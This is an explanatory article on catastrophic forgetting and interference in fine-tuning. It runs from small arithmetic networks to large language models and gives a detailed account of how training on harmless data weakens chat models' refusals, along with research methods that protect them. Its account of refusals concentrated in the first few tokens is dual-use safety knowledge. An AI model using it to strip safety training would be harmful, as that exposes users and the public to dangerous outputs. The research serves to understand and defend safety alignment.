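# Catastrophic forgetting and generalisation in fine-tuning: why learning one behaviour erases or spares others

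## How training on one thing changes another

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network learns something new and suddenly loses much of what it could do before. Smaller or slower losses are simply called forgetting. The problem became widely known in 1989 through work on networks of about a hundred units. It matters today because of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The language models behind chatbots go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and each round can change how a model behaves on text quite unlike the text in that round.

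Fine-tuning erases some behaviours and leaves others intact. It also improves some that no training example had anything to do with, and a few behaviours disappear and later return. An explanation has to start with how a language model produces an answer and what training does to the numbers inside it.

### Tokens, weights and steps

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next. At each place in the answer, called an output position, the probabilities of many thousands of candidate tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers the combined probability of the others. Early positions have an outsized effect because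 every later token depends on the ones before it. For example, an answer that opens with "No" seldom ends in agreement.

The model computes the scores from the prompt by multiplying and adding with its weights, which are adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model). A training example consists of a prompt and a target answer. The loss on that example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each target token, summed over the answer. It is near zero when the model already gives the answer a probability close to one, and large when that probability is low. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. A gradient step multiplies each weight's entry in the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight, which lowers the loss on the example.

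Suppose the prompt is "What colour is the sky?" and at the first position the model gives "Blue" a probability of 0.6, "The" 0.3 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. The wanted answer is "The sky is blue." For this loss, the push on each score equals the target probability (one for the wanted token, zero for the rest) minus the model's own. So the score for "The" goes up by 0.7 times the learning rate, the score for "Blue" goes down by 0.6 times the learning rate, and the other scores go down by a total of 0.1 times the learning rate. "Blue" goes down because the model gave it probability at a position where the target was "The", even though nothing in the example marked it as a bad answer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity for a whole dataset from a simplified linear model. In that model, the signal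 in the first fine-tuning step is the gap between the next-token probabilities in the new data and those the model already had, so there is no signal where the two agree.

Training cannot change these scores directly in a real model, because the model computes them from weights that it also uses for every other prompt. A weight change that raises the score for "The" after the question about the sky will also shift the scores after a question about grass and, to a lesser extent, after one about tax law. A lookup table would avoid this, because editing one row leaves the others unchanged, but it could not answer a question missing from its rows. A network can answer new questions because it reuses its weights, which is also why training on one prompt affects its responses to others.

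### The first-order rule

Interference is the general name for the effect that a weight change made for one task has on the output for another, harmful or helpful. For a single small step, a short derivation gives its size. Write θ for the full list of weights, L_A and L_B for the losses on tasks A and B, g_A and g_B for their gradients, and η for the learning rate. One step of training on A moves the weights to

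θ′ = θ − η g_A

For a small move, the loss on B changes by about the gradient of B times the move. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent:

L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) + g_B · (θ′ − θ)

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Putting −η g_A in the place of θ′ − θ gives

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the rule this way. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) states it for any small update and includes the error term, which shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

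Two weights are enough to see it work. Let η be 0.01 and let the gradient of A be (3, 1). The step lowers the first weight by 0.03 and the second by 0.01, and the loss on A falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. What happens to B depends on B's own gradient:

| Gradient of B | Inner product with (3, 1) | Change in B's loss | Effect on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−2, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | +0.05 | harmed |
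| (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | −0.07 | helped |
| (1, −3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | left alone |

When B's gradient is (−2, 1), raising the first weight would lower B's loss, but the step for A lowers that weight. When B's gradient is (1, −3), B depends on both of the weights that A changed, yet its loss stays the same, because the change in the first weight lowers it by 0.03 and the change in the second raises it by 0.03. Training on A can therefore harm B when they share weights, but it doesn't always. In a model with billions of weights, an inner product of exactly zero is unlikely, but two unrelated gradients with that many entries will often have one that is small relative to their magnitudes.

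The dot product of two tasks' gradients is the same whichever task comes first. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, built a training method on this symmetry. They use "interference" only for a negative product and call a positive one "transfer". They point out that reducing the overlap between the weights two tasks use reduces how much the tasks can harm or help each other.

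*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested the rule on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion weights. It took the benchmark questions whose gradients had a negative similarity to the training gradient, ranked them by the magnitude of that similarity, and compared the top third with the bottom third. After fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the top third and 1.4% of the bottom third on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. On a set of medical questions the gap was narrower, 62.8% against 20.6%. Both groups had negative similarity, so the comparison supports the magnitude of the similarity as a predictor of forgetting but does not test its sign. The model also forgot a good deal of the bottom third of the medical questions, where the rule predicts little forgetting.

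The rule describes one small step, and it is least useful for tasks the model already does well. If the model is at a minimum of B's loss, B's gradient is close to zero, so the predicted change is also close to zero, regardless of the training on A. The harm then comes from the curvature of the loss, which the rule does not include. This harm grows with the square of the distance travelled, so ten steps in the same direction raise B's loss about a hundred times as much as one.

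Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how well a first-order model describes the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights on new facts and tracked 64 older facts in each. For every older fact they recorded the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. They then made small changes to the weights, repeated the same training and measured how the margins changed. A first-order model built from these changes predicted the effect of new small changes almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five predictions of actual forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting one fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had tested the first-order model. They also used the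 small changes to compute an upper limit on the chance that a fact's margin would fall to a boundary near zero, assuming that each fact's sensitivity to the weights stayed constant during training. That limit failed on 34 facts across 14 of 112 conditions, and for all 34 the measured change in sensitivity was at least as large as the fact's distance from the boundary. A stricter limit that allowed for this change held in all 112 conditions but covered fewer facts.

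So the inner product is a good guide to the direction of a single step's effect, but not to the result of a long training run.

### Ones and twos

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen made the problem famous with an experiment that trained a small network on arithmetic. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Twelve input units encoded each of the two digits, and the remaining four encoded the operation. Each digit activated three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 shared two active units.

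A neural network first learned the "ones facts", the 17 sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no errors. It then trained only on the 17 "twos facts", from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

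The network was large enough to learn all the problems, and did so when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together from the start. Only the order of training had changed. During training on the twos, there were no examples of the ones to correct a step that damaged them. The coding of the digits probably made the forgetting worse. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+3 differ in a single active unit of the first digit, but the correct answers are 4 and 5. Nearly all the weights that produce one answer also produce the other, so a step towards 5 on the second problem is close to a step away from 4 on the first, which makes the inner product in the rule negative.

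Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of collapse in 1990 in networks of several types and sizes that had to recognise items they had studied. In his 1999 review, French attributed the collapse to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise. He also described "weight cliffs" in the space of possible weights, where even a small change ruins earlier learning.

*Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) argues that the tasks were never in conflict, because the ones and the twos follow the same rule. On this view, a network able to learn the procedure of addition, instead of a list of sums, would get better at the ones by practising the twos. If that is right, the sign of the inner product depends on how the network has solved task B as well as on what the tasks are. A finding in French's review supports this idea.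 McRae and Hetherington trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain before the sequential lessons, and catastrophic interference disappeared. Language models start fine-tuning after much longer training of the same sort, which may be one reason why they tend to lose particular things and seldom collapse as the adding network did.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies the answers and the model learns to predict them word by word, as in the example of the sky. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more probable. These answers are usually on-policy data, meaning that they are sampled from the model as it stands during training (a "policy" is a model's way of choosing outputs). Off-model data are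 training answers written by a different model. SFT can also use on-policy data, so the 
training method doesn't determine the source of the data. The source matters because, as the arithmetic above shows, a target token produces a small push if the model already gives it a high probability and a large push if the model gives it a low one.

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model's outputs is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

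KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

with the sum running over all tokens y. It is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows when P favours tokens that Q considers unlikely. The order matters. If the original model splits its probability 50:50 between two tokens and the fine-tuned model splits it 90:10, the divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.51 with the original as P and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as P. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting itself as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, which suits a measure of this kind. The definition is a broad one. A model that has learned to answer the same questions correctly in a different tone has changed its outputs a great deal and may have lost nothing else.

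Fine-tuning methods also differ in which weights they may touch. Full fine-tuning may change every weight of the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small added matrix, the product of two thin ones. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by

W + BA

If W is 4096 by 4096, a common size in models with several billion weights, and the rank is 16, then B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so there are 131,072 to train, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. A reduces each input vector to 16 numbers, and B computes the correction from only those. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed constant.

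The rank limits how varied the change can be, but not how large, so a rank-1 update with large enough entries can ruin a model. Freezing W also doesn't protect everything W does, because the model adds BA to it on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Su and Zhang cite a 2024 comparison by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

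### Measuring a loss

The obvious way to measure forgetting is to test the old task before and after the new training. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) calls this *retention* and lists it as the most prominent of four measures. Another is relearning, or how quickly the network recovers the old task when trained on it again. The other two measure how much the active units for two inputs overlap and how much training on one input changes the error on another. These two can show interference even while the network is learning a single task, when there is no earlier task to retest.

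Retention in language models is usually measured as accuracy on a benchmark, but this average can hide large changes in which questions a model gets right. A model that scores 70% on a four-option test of 1,000 questions both before and after fine-tuning may have kept all 700 correct answers, or it may have lost 120 and gained 120 others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare results question by question. They measure forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and they report changes from wrong to right separately, arguing that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another.

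Some answers that appear forgotten were only lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options, luck contributes (1 − a)/(k − 1) to its score a, which is 10 of the 70 points in this example. Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance by multiplying the luck before training by the error rate after it, here 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. Subtracting these lowers the measured forgetting from 12% to 9%. This correction may be too small, because a model that knows the same 60% of the answers both times and guesses afresh on the other 40% would flip from right to wrong on 40% × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of the questions with no change in knowledge.

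They applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 generation of 2024 and its descendants. Forgetting was low to moderate in most of them, less than they had expected from the older literature. It was worse for questions on culture and general knowledge, while the same training often improved mathematics and logic. Some of the losses came from how the answers were formatted. Models trained on code would put an answer inside a Python program, and others replied with a number where the test required a letter, so they were marked wrong on questions they may well have been able to answer.

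When a model stops producing a behaviour, the behaviour may have been erased, so that the model would have to learn it anew, or only suppressed, so that the model can still produce it but doesn't. A test of retention can't distinguish the two, so researchers began testing relearning early on. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment until learning the twos had destroyed the network's performance on the ones. They then trained it on the ones together with a set it had never seen, the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes, but accuracy on the threes was about as high by then, so this result alone is weak evidence that the network had retained anything. Over the first 25 passes, however, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some trace of the ones must have survived in the weights. French adds that later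 work found cases of forgetting with no such trace.

Luo and colleagues have since separated the two processes in small transformers, the type of network on which current language models run. They used an existing artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which every hidden symbol has, for instance, six interchangeable expansions. They trained the networks on all six, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three and added nothing new. The networks soon almost stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero. Yet when those expansions appeared in a prompt, the networks still interpreted them correctly and predicted the continuation almost as well as possible. Their internal representations of a missing expansion and its permitted synonyms also stayed nearly identical. These abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude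 more training.

On this account, the two losses have different causes. Suppression follows the training signal and takes time proportional to one over the learning rate. The representations decay because random noise builds up in the weights long after the behaviour has gone, and this takes time proportional to one over the learning rate squared. Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to decay. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their starting values delayed or prevented the decay. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a transformer that learned two languages and then trained on only one of them. A surviving representation is still only indirect evidence that the behaviour can be recovered, since a network might read an expression correctly but be unable to write it. The direct test is whether the behaviour comes back without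 fresh examples, and in some language models it does.

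## Refusals lost after training on harmless answers

Once a chat model can write fluently, developers fine-tune it to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons and other harms. Customers often fine-tune it again for their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this further fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the training data are harmless.

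The researchers tested two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's answers, and Databricks employees wrote Dolly. They also attached an image encoder to Llama-2 and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each training run made one pass through its dataset, and Llama-2 had full fine-tuning at the officially recommended settings. Before and after training, the models answered 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

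| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in every case, but more than two-thirds of the requests still did not get a top-scoring reply. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than the rest, in both models and on all the datasets. A higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged into each step) generally made the loss of refusals worse. More passes through Alpaca did not always worsen it, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. The rate of top-scoring replies therefore depends on both the model's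 willingness to answer and its ability to, so it can be low even when some refusals have been lost.

Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 250 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original 5.5%.

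The order of training also matters. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that models forget more of their safety tuning when it comes before training on another task than when it comes after. They also disproportionately forgot safety information about certain groups of people. The first-order rule is symmetric between the two tasks, so it cannot produce an order effect. But no later training disturbs the task that comes last, which in commercial practice is training on the customer's data.

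The effect also appears in models released after 2023. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models from 2024, after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss was smaller than after training on harmful answers. Both models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the biggest ones.

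### Refusal in the first few words

Training on mathematics or summarising can affect refusals, and one influential explanation concerns which part of an answer determines whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their aligned versions, which developers have also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

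Refusals were very uniform. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the base models such an opening and let them continue. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when no opening was supplied, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. Refusal training therefore needs to add only the opening. A model without that training can already complete a refusal once it has started one, presumably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked.

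To test whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi, Panda and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' probabilities for each token, given the request and the answer up to that point. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so further into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

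They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't naturally write example answers that start to help with a crime and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the grader has little there to penalise. Neither method gives much training signal at the later positions.

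The same argument in symbols is short. If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay as high as it was in the base model, so the refusal then depends on the first factor staying low.

### Two openings in competition

How easily the first factor can rise again depends on the scores at the first position, which are called logits before the model turns them into probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens have a realistic chance there, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer. If the refusing token leads by d, its probability is

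P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the refusing token leads by 3, its probability is 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.95. If training on harmless answers shifts the difference by 4 in favour of the helpful opening, the refusing token is 1 behind, and its probability falls to 1 / (1 + 2.72) = 0.27. Because the rest of the answer follows from the opening, the model now refuses about once in four times instead of 19 times in 20, though it may still have everything it needs to write the refusal.

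The same shift does much less to a refusal with a larger lead. A lead of 6 would drop to 2, and the probability from 0.998 to 0.88. A shift of equal size on every request would therefore remove the refusals with the smallest leads and spare others, which may partly explain why some categories of request lost more refusals than others. Testing can make the change look more sudden than it is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token. Under that rule, a lead of 3 and a lead of 0.1 both give a refusal every time, and the refusal disappears all at once when the lead falls below zero. Any two behaviours that need different openings, such as pirate speech and a fixed phrase, compete in this way.

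To understand why harmless data shifts the scores on harmful requests, Qi, Panda and colleagues looked at the gradients when Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on two harmless datasets. Samsum contains summaries of conversations, and the answers in SQL Create Context are database queries. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Chat training had made the model very confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new answers began directly with the summary or the query.

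Training on harmless answers has little direct effect on refusals. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 on a harmless request and gives 0.05 to "SELECT", the first word of the wanted query. One training step raises the score for "SELECT" by 0.95 times the learning rate and lowers the score for "Sure" by 0.90 times the learning rate. The score for a token that opens a refusal, with a probability of perhaps 0.01 on this request, falls by only 0.01 times the learning rate. The large changes favour a direct start over a polite preamble, and they affect harmful requests only because the model uses the same weights for them.

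The timing of the lost refusals fits the hypothesis of Qi, Panda and colleagues that the large early gradients caused them. After just 10 gradient steps on the database queries, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen from 1.5% to 13.6%, and more than 600 steps brought it only to 14.9%. On Samsum it reached 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end. Nearly 90% of the increase came while the model was still learning how the new answers begin. But the hypothesis doesn't fully explain how the gradients did the damage. Making "Sure" less likely should by itself make a harmful answer that opens with "Sure" less likely, so the damage has to come from the rising score of direct answers, or from some less orderly change at the same position. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how the output probabilities changed at each position in a different run, in which the training answers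 were harmful. The first tokens changed most in that run too.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If lost refusals come from changes at the first few positions, keeping those positions steady should save them. Qi, Panda and colleagues altered the loss so that each position has its own brake. For a target token whose probability was p₀ in the original aligned model and is p now, the new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by

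w = 2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the target's probability rises above p₀, w shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Once training has made a token ten times as probable as before, its gradient keeps 48% of its strength at the first position, 2% at the next four, and 89% from the sixth onwards.

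They combined this with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 10 steps. The combination worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but separate tests of each part make the result harder to interpret. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests the model answered after each kind of harmless training. Before training, it answered 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | First tokens held, no warm-up | Both |
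| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context (queries) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Constraining the first tokens was enough to prevent the loss of refusals on the database queries. On the summaries, it did almost nothing without the warm-up, while the warm-up alone prevented nearly all the loss. A constraint that was equally weak at every position did about as well on these two datasets, at 3.9% and 3.3%. The evidence for focusing on the first five tokens is stronger for training on harmful answers, where the warm-up alone made no difference and the constraint alone cut the rate from 88.9% to 29.1%.

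For harmless data, the safest reading is that large early steps do most of the damage. This still agrees with the account of the opening, where the early gradients are largest. At the first step p equals p₀ everywhere, so the brake does not yet limit those gradients, and a few full-sized steps can do the harm before it engages. The result also fits the 2023 finding about higher learning rates, but it does not show that protecting the first positions is necessary.

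The loss in performance was small. Llama-2's scores for summaries and queries stayed within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, though its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

An aligned Gemma model of similar size kept nearly all its refusals after training on the same three datasets. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. Its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's, which may fully explain the difference. The mathematics problems did little harm to either model's refusals, but *RefusalGuard* found that the same dataset did substantial damage in newer models trained with LoRA. The damage a dataset does to refusals evidently depends on the model and the training settings as well as on what the examples contain.

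### Behaviour later in the answer

A refusal that depends on one choice is fragile, so a model that can still refuse later in its answer should withstand harmless training better. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of these training samples the model had to refuse from the start, and in the other half the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. To preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests with its own earlier answers. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

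Afterwards the aligned model's probabilities differed from the base model's well into a harmful answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries, it answered 2.1% of harmful requests, while the original chat model answered 23.4% after the same fine-tuning. With the database queries, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. A second chance to refuse could explain some of this difference. If a model refuses at the opening with probability 0.27 and would stop half of the remaining harmful answers at a later point, it completes 0.73 × 0.5, or about 37%, of them instead of 73%. But half the samples were plain refusals from the first word, which may also have widened the lead at the first position, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of later chances to refuse.

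How far into an answer safety training has an effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. At each position in 200 rejected answers, it measured how strongly training had suppressed the unsafe token. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one, so even standard training evidently has some effect that far in.

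Some behaviours have nothing to do with how an answer opens. Suppose a model ends every answer with "Stay curious." After the last ordinary sentence, "Stay" competes with the token that ends the answer. If the model gives "Stay" a probability of 0.95 and the new training answers simply stop there, each example pushes the ending token up by about 0.95 times the learning rate. Harmless data never put such direct pressure on refusals, so the phrase should disappear quickly even though it comes late in the answer. Losing it should not affect the rest of the answer, because no later token depends on it. Training that changed only how answers begin should mostly leave the phrase intact.

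So the account predicts losses wherever the new answers differ from what the model would have written, including late in an answer. It also predicts that a loss at the opening will cause the most further losses. The two Qi papers do not test this, because they measure refusal, which is settled at the start of the answer. A clean test would teach one model the phrase as an opening and another the same phrase as a closing, then train both on the same harmless answers.

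### Recognising harm and answering anyway

After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model may answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes a way to filter out training examples that weaken refusals, reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still identify harmful prompts but have become more compliant overall. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly theorises that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to a refusal, and that this would explain why refusals are both easy to lose and easy to restore.

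On this view, the lost refusals are a case of suppression. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' small transformers stopped writing certain expressions but still interpreted them correctly. The evidence about recognition is indirect, though, because researchers can often extract information from a network that it does not use in its answers.

Whether harmful content can be detected from a model's internal state also depends on which tokens are examined. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested how well a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless content using that state partway through an answer. The signal was weak at the tokens the model had just written, but strong when the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. It became clearer as the harmful answer went on. A test that uses only the answer's own tokens could therefore suggest that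 the model doesn't represent the content as harmful. Formatting tokens appear in every chat prompt, so they could also carry trained behaviour from one prompt to another.

### Features that overlap

The network computes the scores at the first position from its internal state. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2-Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 entries, so it marks a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Many researchers think a concept such as "this is a question" or "the person is called Mike" corresponds to a direction in that space, which they call a feature. The network expresses a concept more strongly by moving the activations further along its direction. A later layer can compute this strength as the inner product of the activations and the direction.

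If every feature were orthogonal to every other, meaning that their inner products were all zero, a change in one would leave the rest as they were. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions of that kind, and a language model needs far more concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, it copes by giving the concepts directions that are only roughly orthogonal. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, and the price is some spillover. Let x be the activations, and let f_j and f_k be two features of length one. Adding an amount δ of feature j changes the reading of feature k to

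f_k · (x + δ f_j) = f_k · x + δ (f_k · f_j)

For directions of length one, the inner product f_k · f_j is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, raising feature j by 10 raises feature k by 3, whatever the two concepts mean.

The Welch bound, a theorem, sets a minimum for the average spillover. If n directions share a space of m dimensions, the mean squared cosine between different directions is at least (n − m) / (m(n − 1)). For 32,768 features in GPT-2-Small's 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0013, or a typical cosine of about 0.036. Most pairs of features can therefore be nearly independent, and the serious interference comes from the minority of pairs with much larger cosines.

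Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for such pairs in GPT-2-Small and the even smaller Pythia-70M. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions out of a long list. They paired 480 target features in GPT-2-Small and 180 in Pythia-70M with features of unrelated meaning, with cosine similarities from nearly zero to above 0.4. Then they steered the model by adding the unrelated feature's direction to its activations as it ran, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved towards words typical of the target.

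The probabilities moved towards the target, and they moved more at higher cosines. This relationship held after adjusting statistically for any remaining similarity in meaning. The effects were generally much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. In another version of the experiment, Gong and colleagues steered with directions taken from the gradients of a feature's most typical words. The effects were roughly ten times larger but hardly depended on the cosine, and steering with the target's own gradient worked less well than steering with the gradients of interfering features. The angle between two features therefore explains some of the spillover, but much of it has other causes.

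If angles matter, making the features more orthogonal should make changes more precise. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, put a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They trained it with a penalty on overlapping directions and adapted the model around it with LoRA. They tested it on 30 mathematics problems about men by swapping the feature for one first name with the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared correctly in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

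Other measures changed less regularly with the penalty. One was the share of the original wording that survived the swap, since a precise change should replace only the name. This share was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The strongest penalty therefore reduced the interference somewhat, but the interference did not fall steadily as the penalty increased.

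### From overlap to forgetting

Steering changes the activations for the moment and leaves the weights alone, whereas forgetting comes from changed weights. For a single layer, the connection between the two is easy to derive. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and training on one prompt calls for a push g on the layer's output. The gradient step adds η g xᵀ to W, which is a matrix made by multiplying every entry of g by every entry of x. On another prompt, where the input to the layer is x′, the output then changes by

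η g xᵀ x′ = η g (x · x′)

The other prompt gets the same change, scaled by the inner product of the two inputs. If each input consisted of a single feature of length one, and the cosine between the features were 0.3, the other prompt would get 30% of the first prompt's change. Training on one subject can therefore alter the answers on another when their features overlap.

Any two chat requests also share some features directly, since both are instructions in the same format. Training a model to answer database queries directly could therefore make it more likely to answer harmful requests, even without superposition. The derivation does not show whether shared features or superposition matters more, and in a real network the effect passes through many layers that all change together. The steering experiments measured spillover between activations in a network whose weights stayed fixed. The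 claim that the same overlap causes forgetting during training is an inference from those measurements and the algebra, neither of which concerns refusals.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, study something closer to forgetting itself, although they work with components larger than features, mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons that process each token separately. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation. To find the components each task relied on, they removed the key words from the input and estimated how much the resulting change along each internal connection would alter the scores. They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated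 effects for each task. As a check, they replaced the signals along those connections with the ones from the input without the key words, which lowered the models' performance by 79 to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67%.

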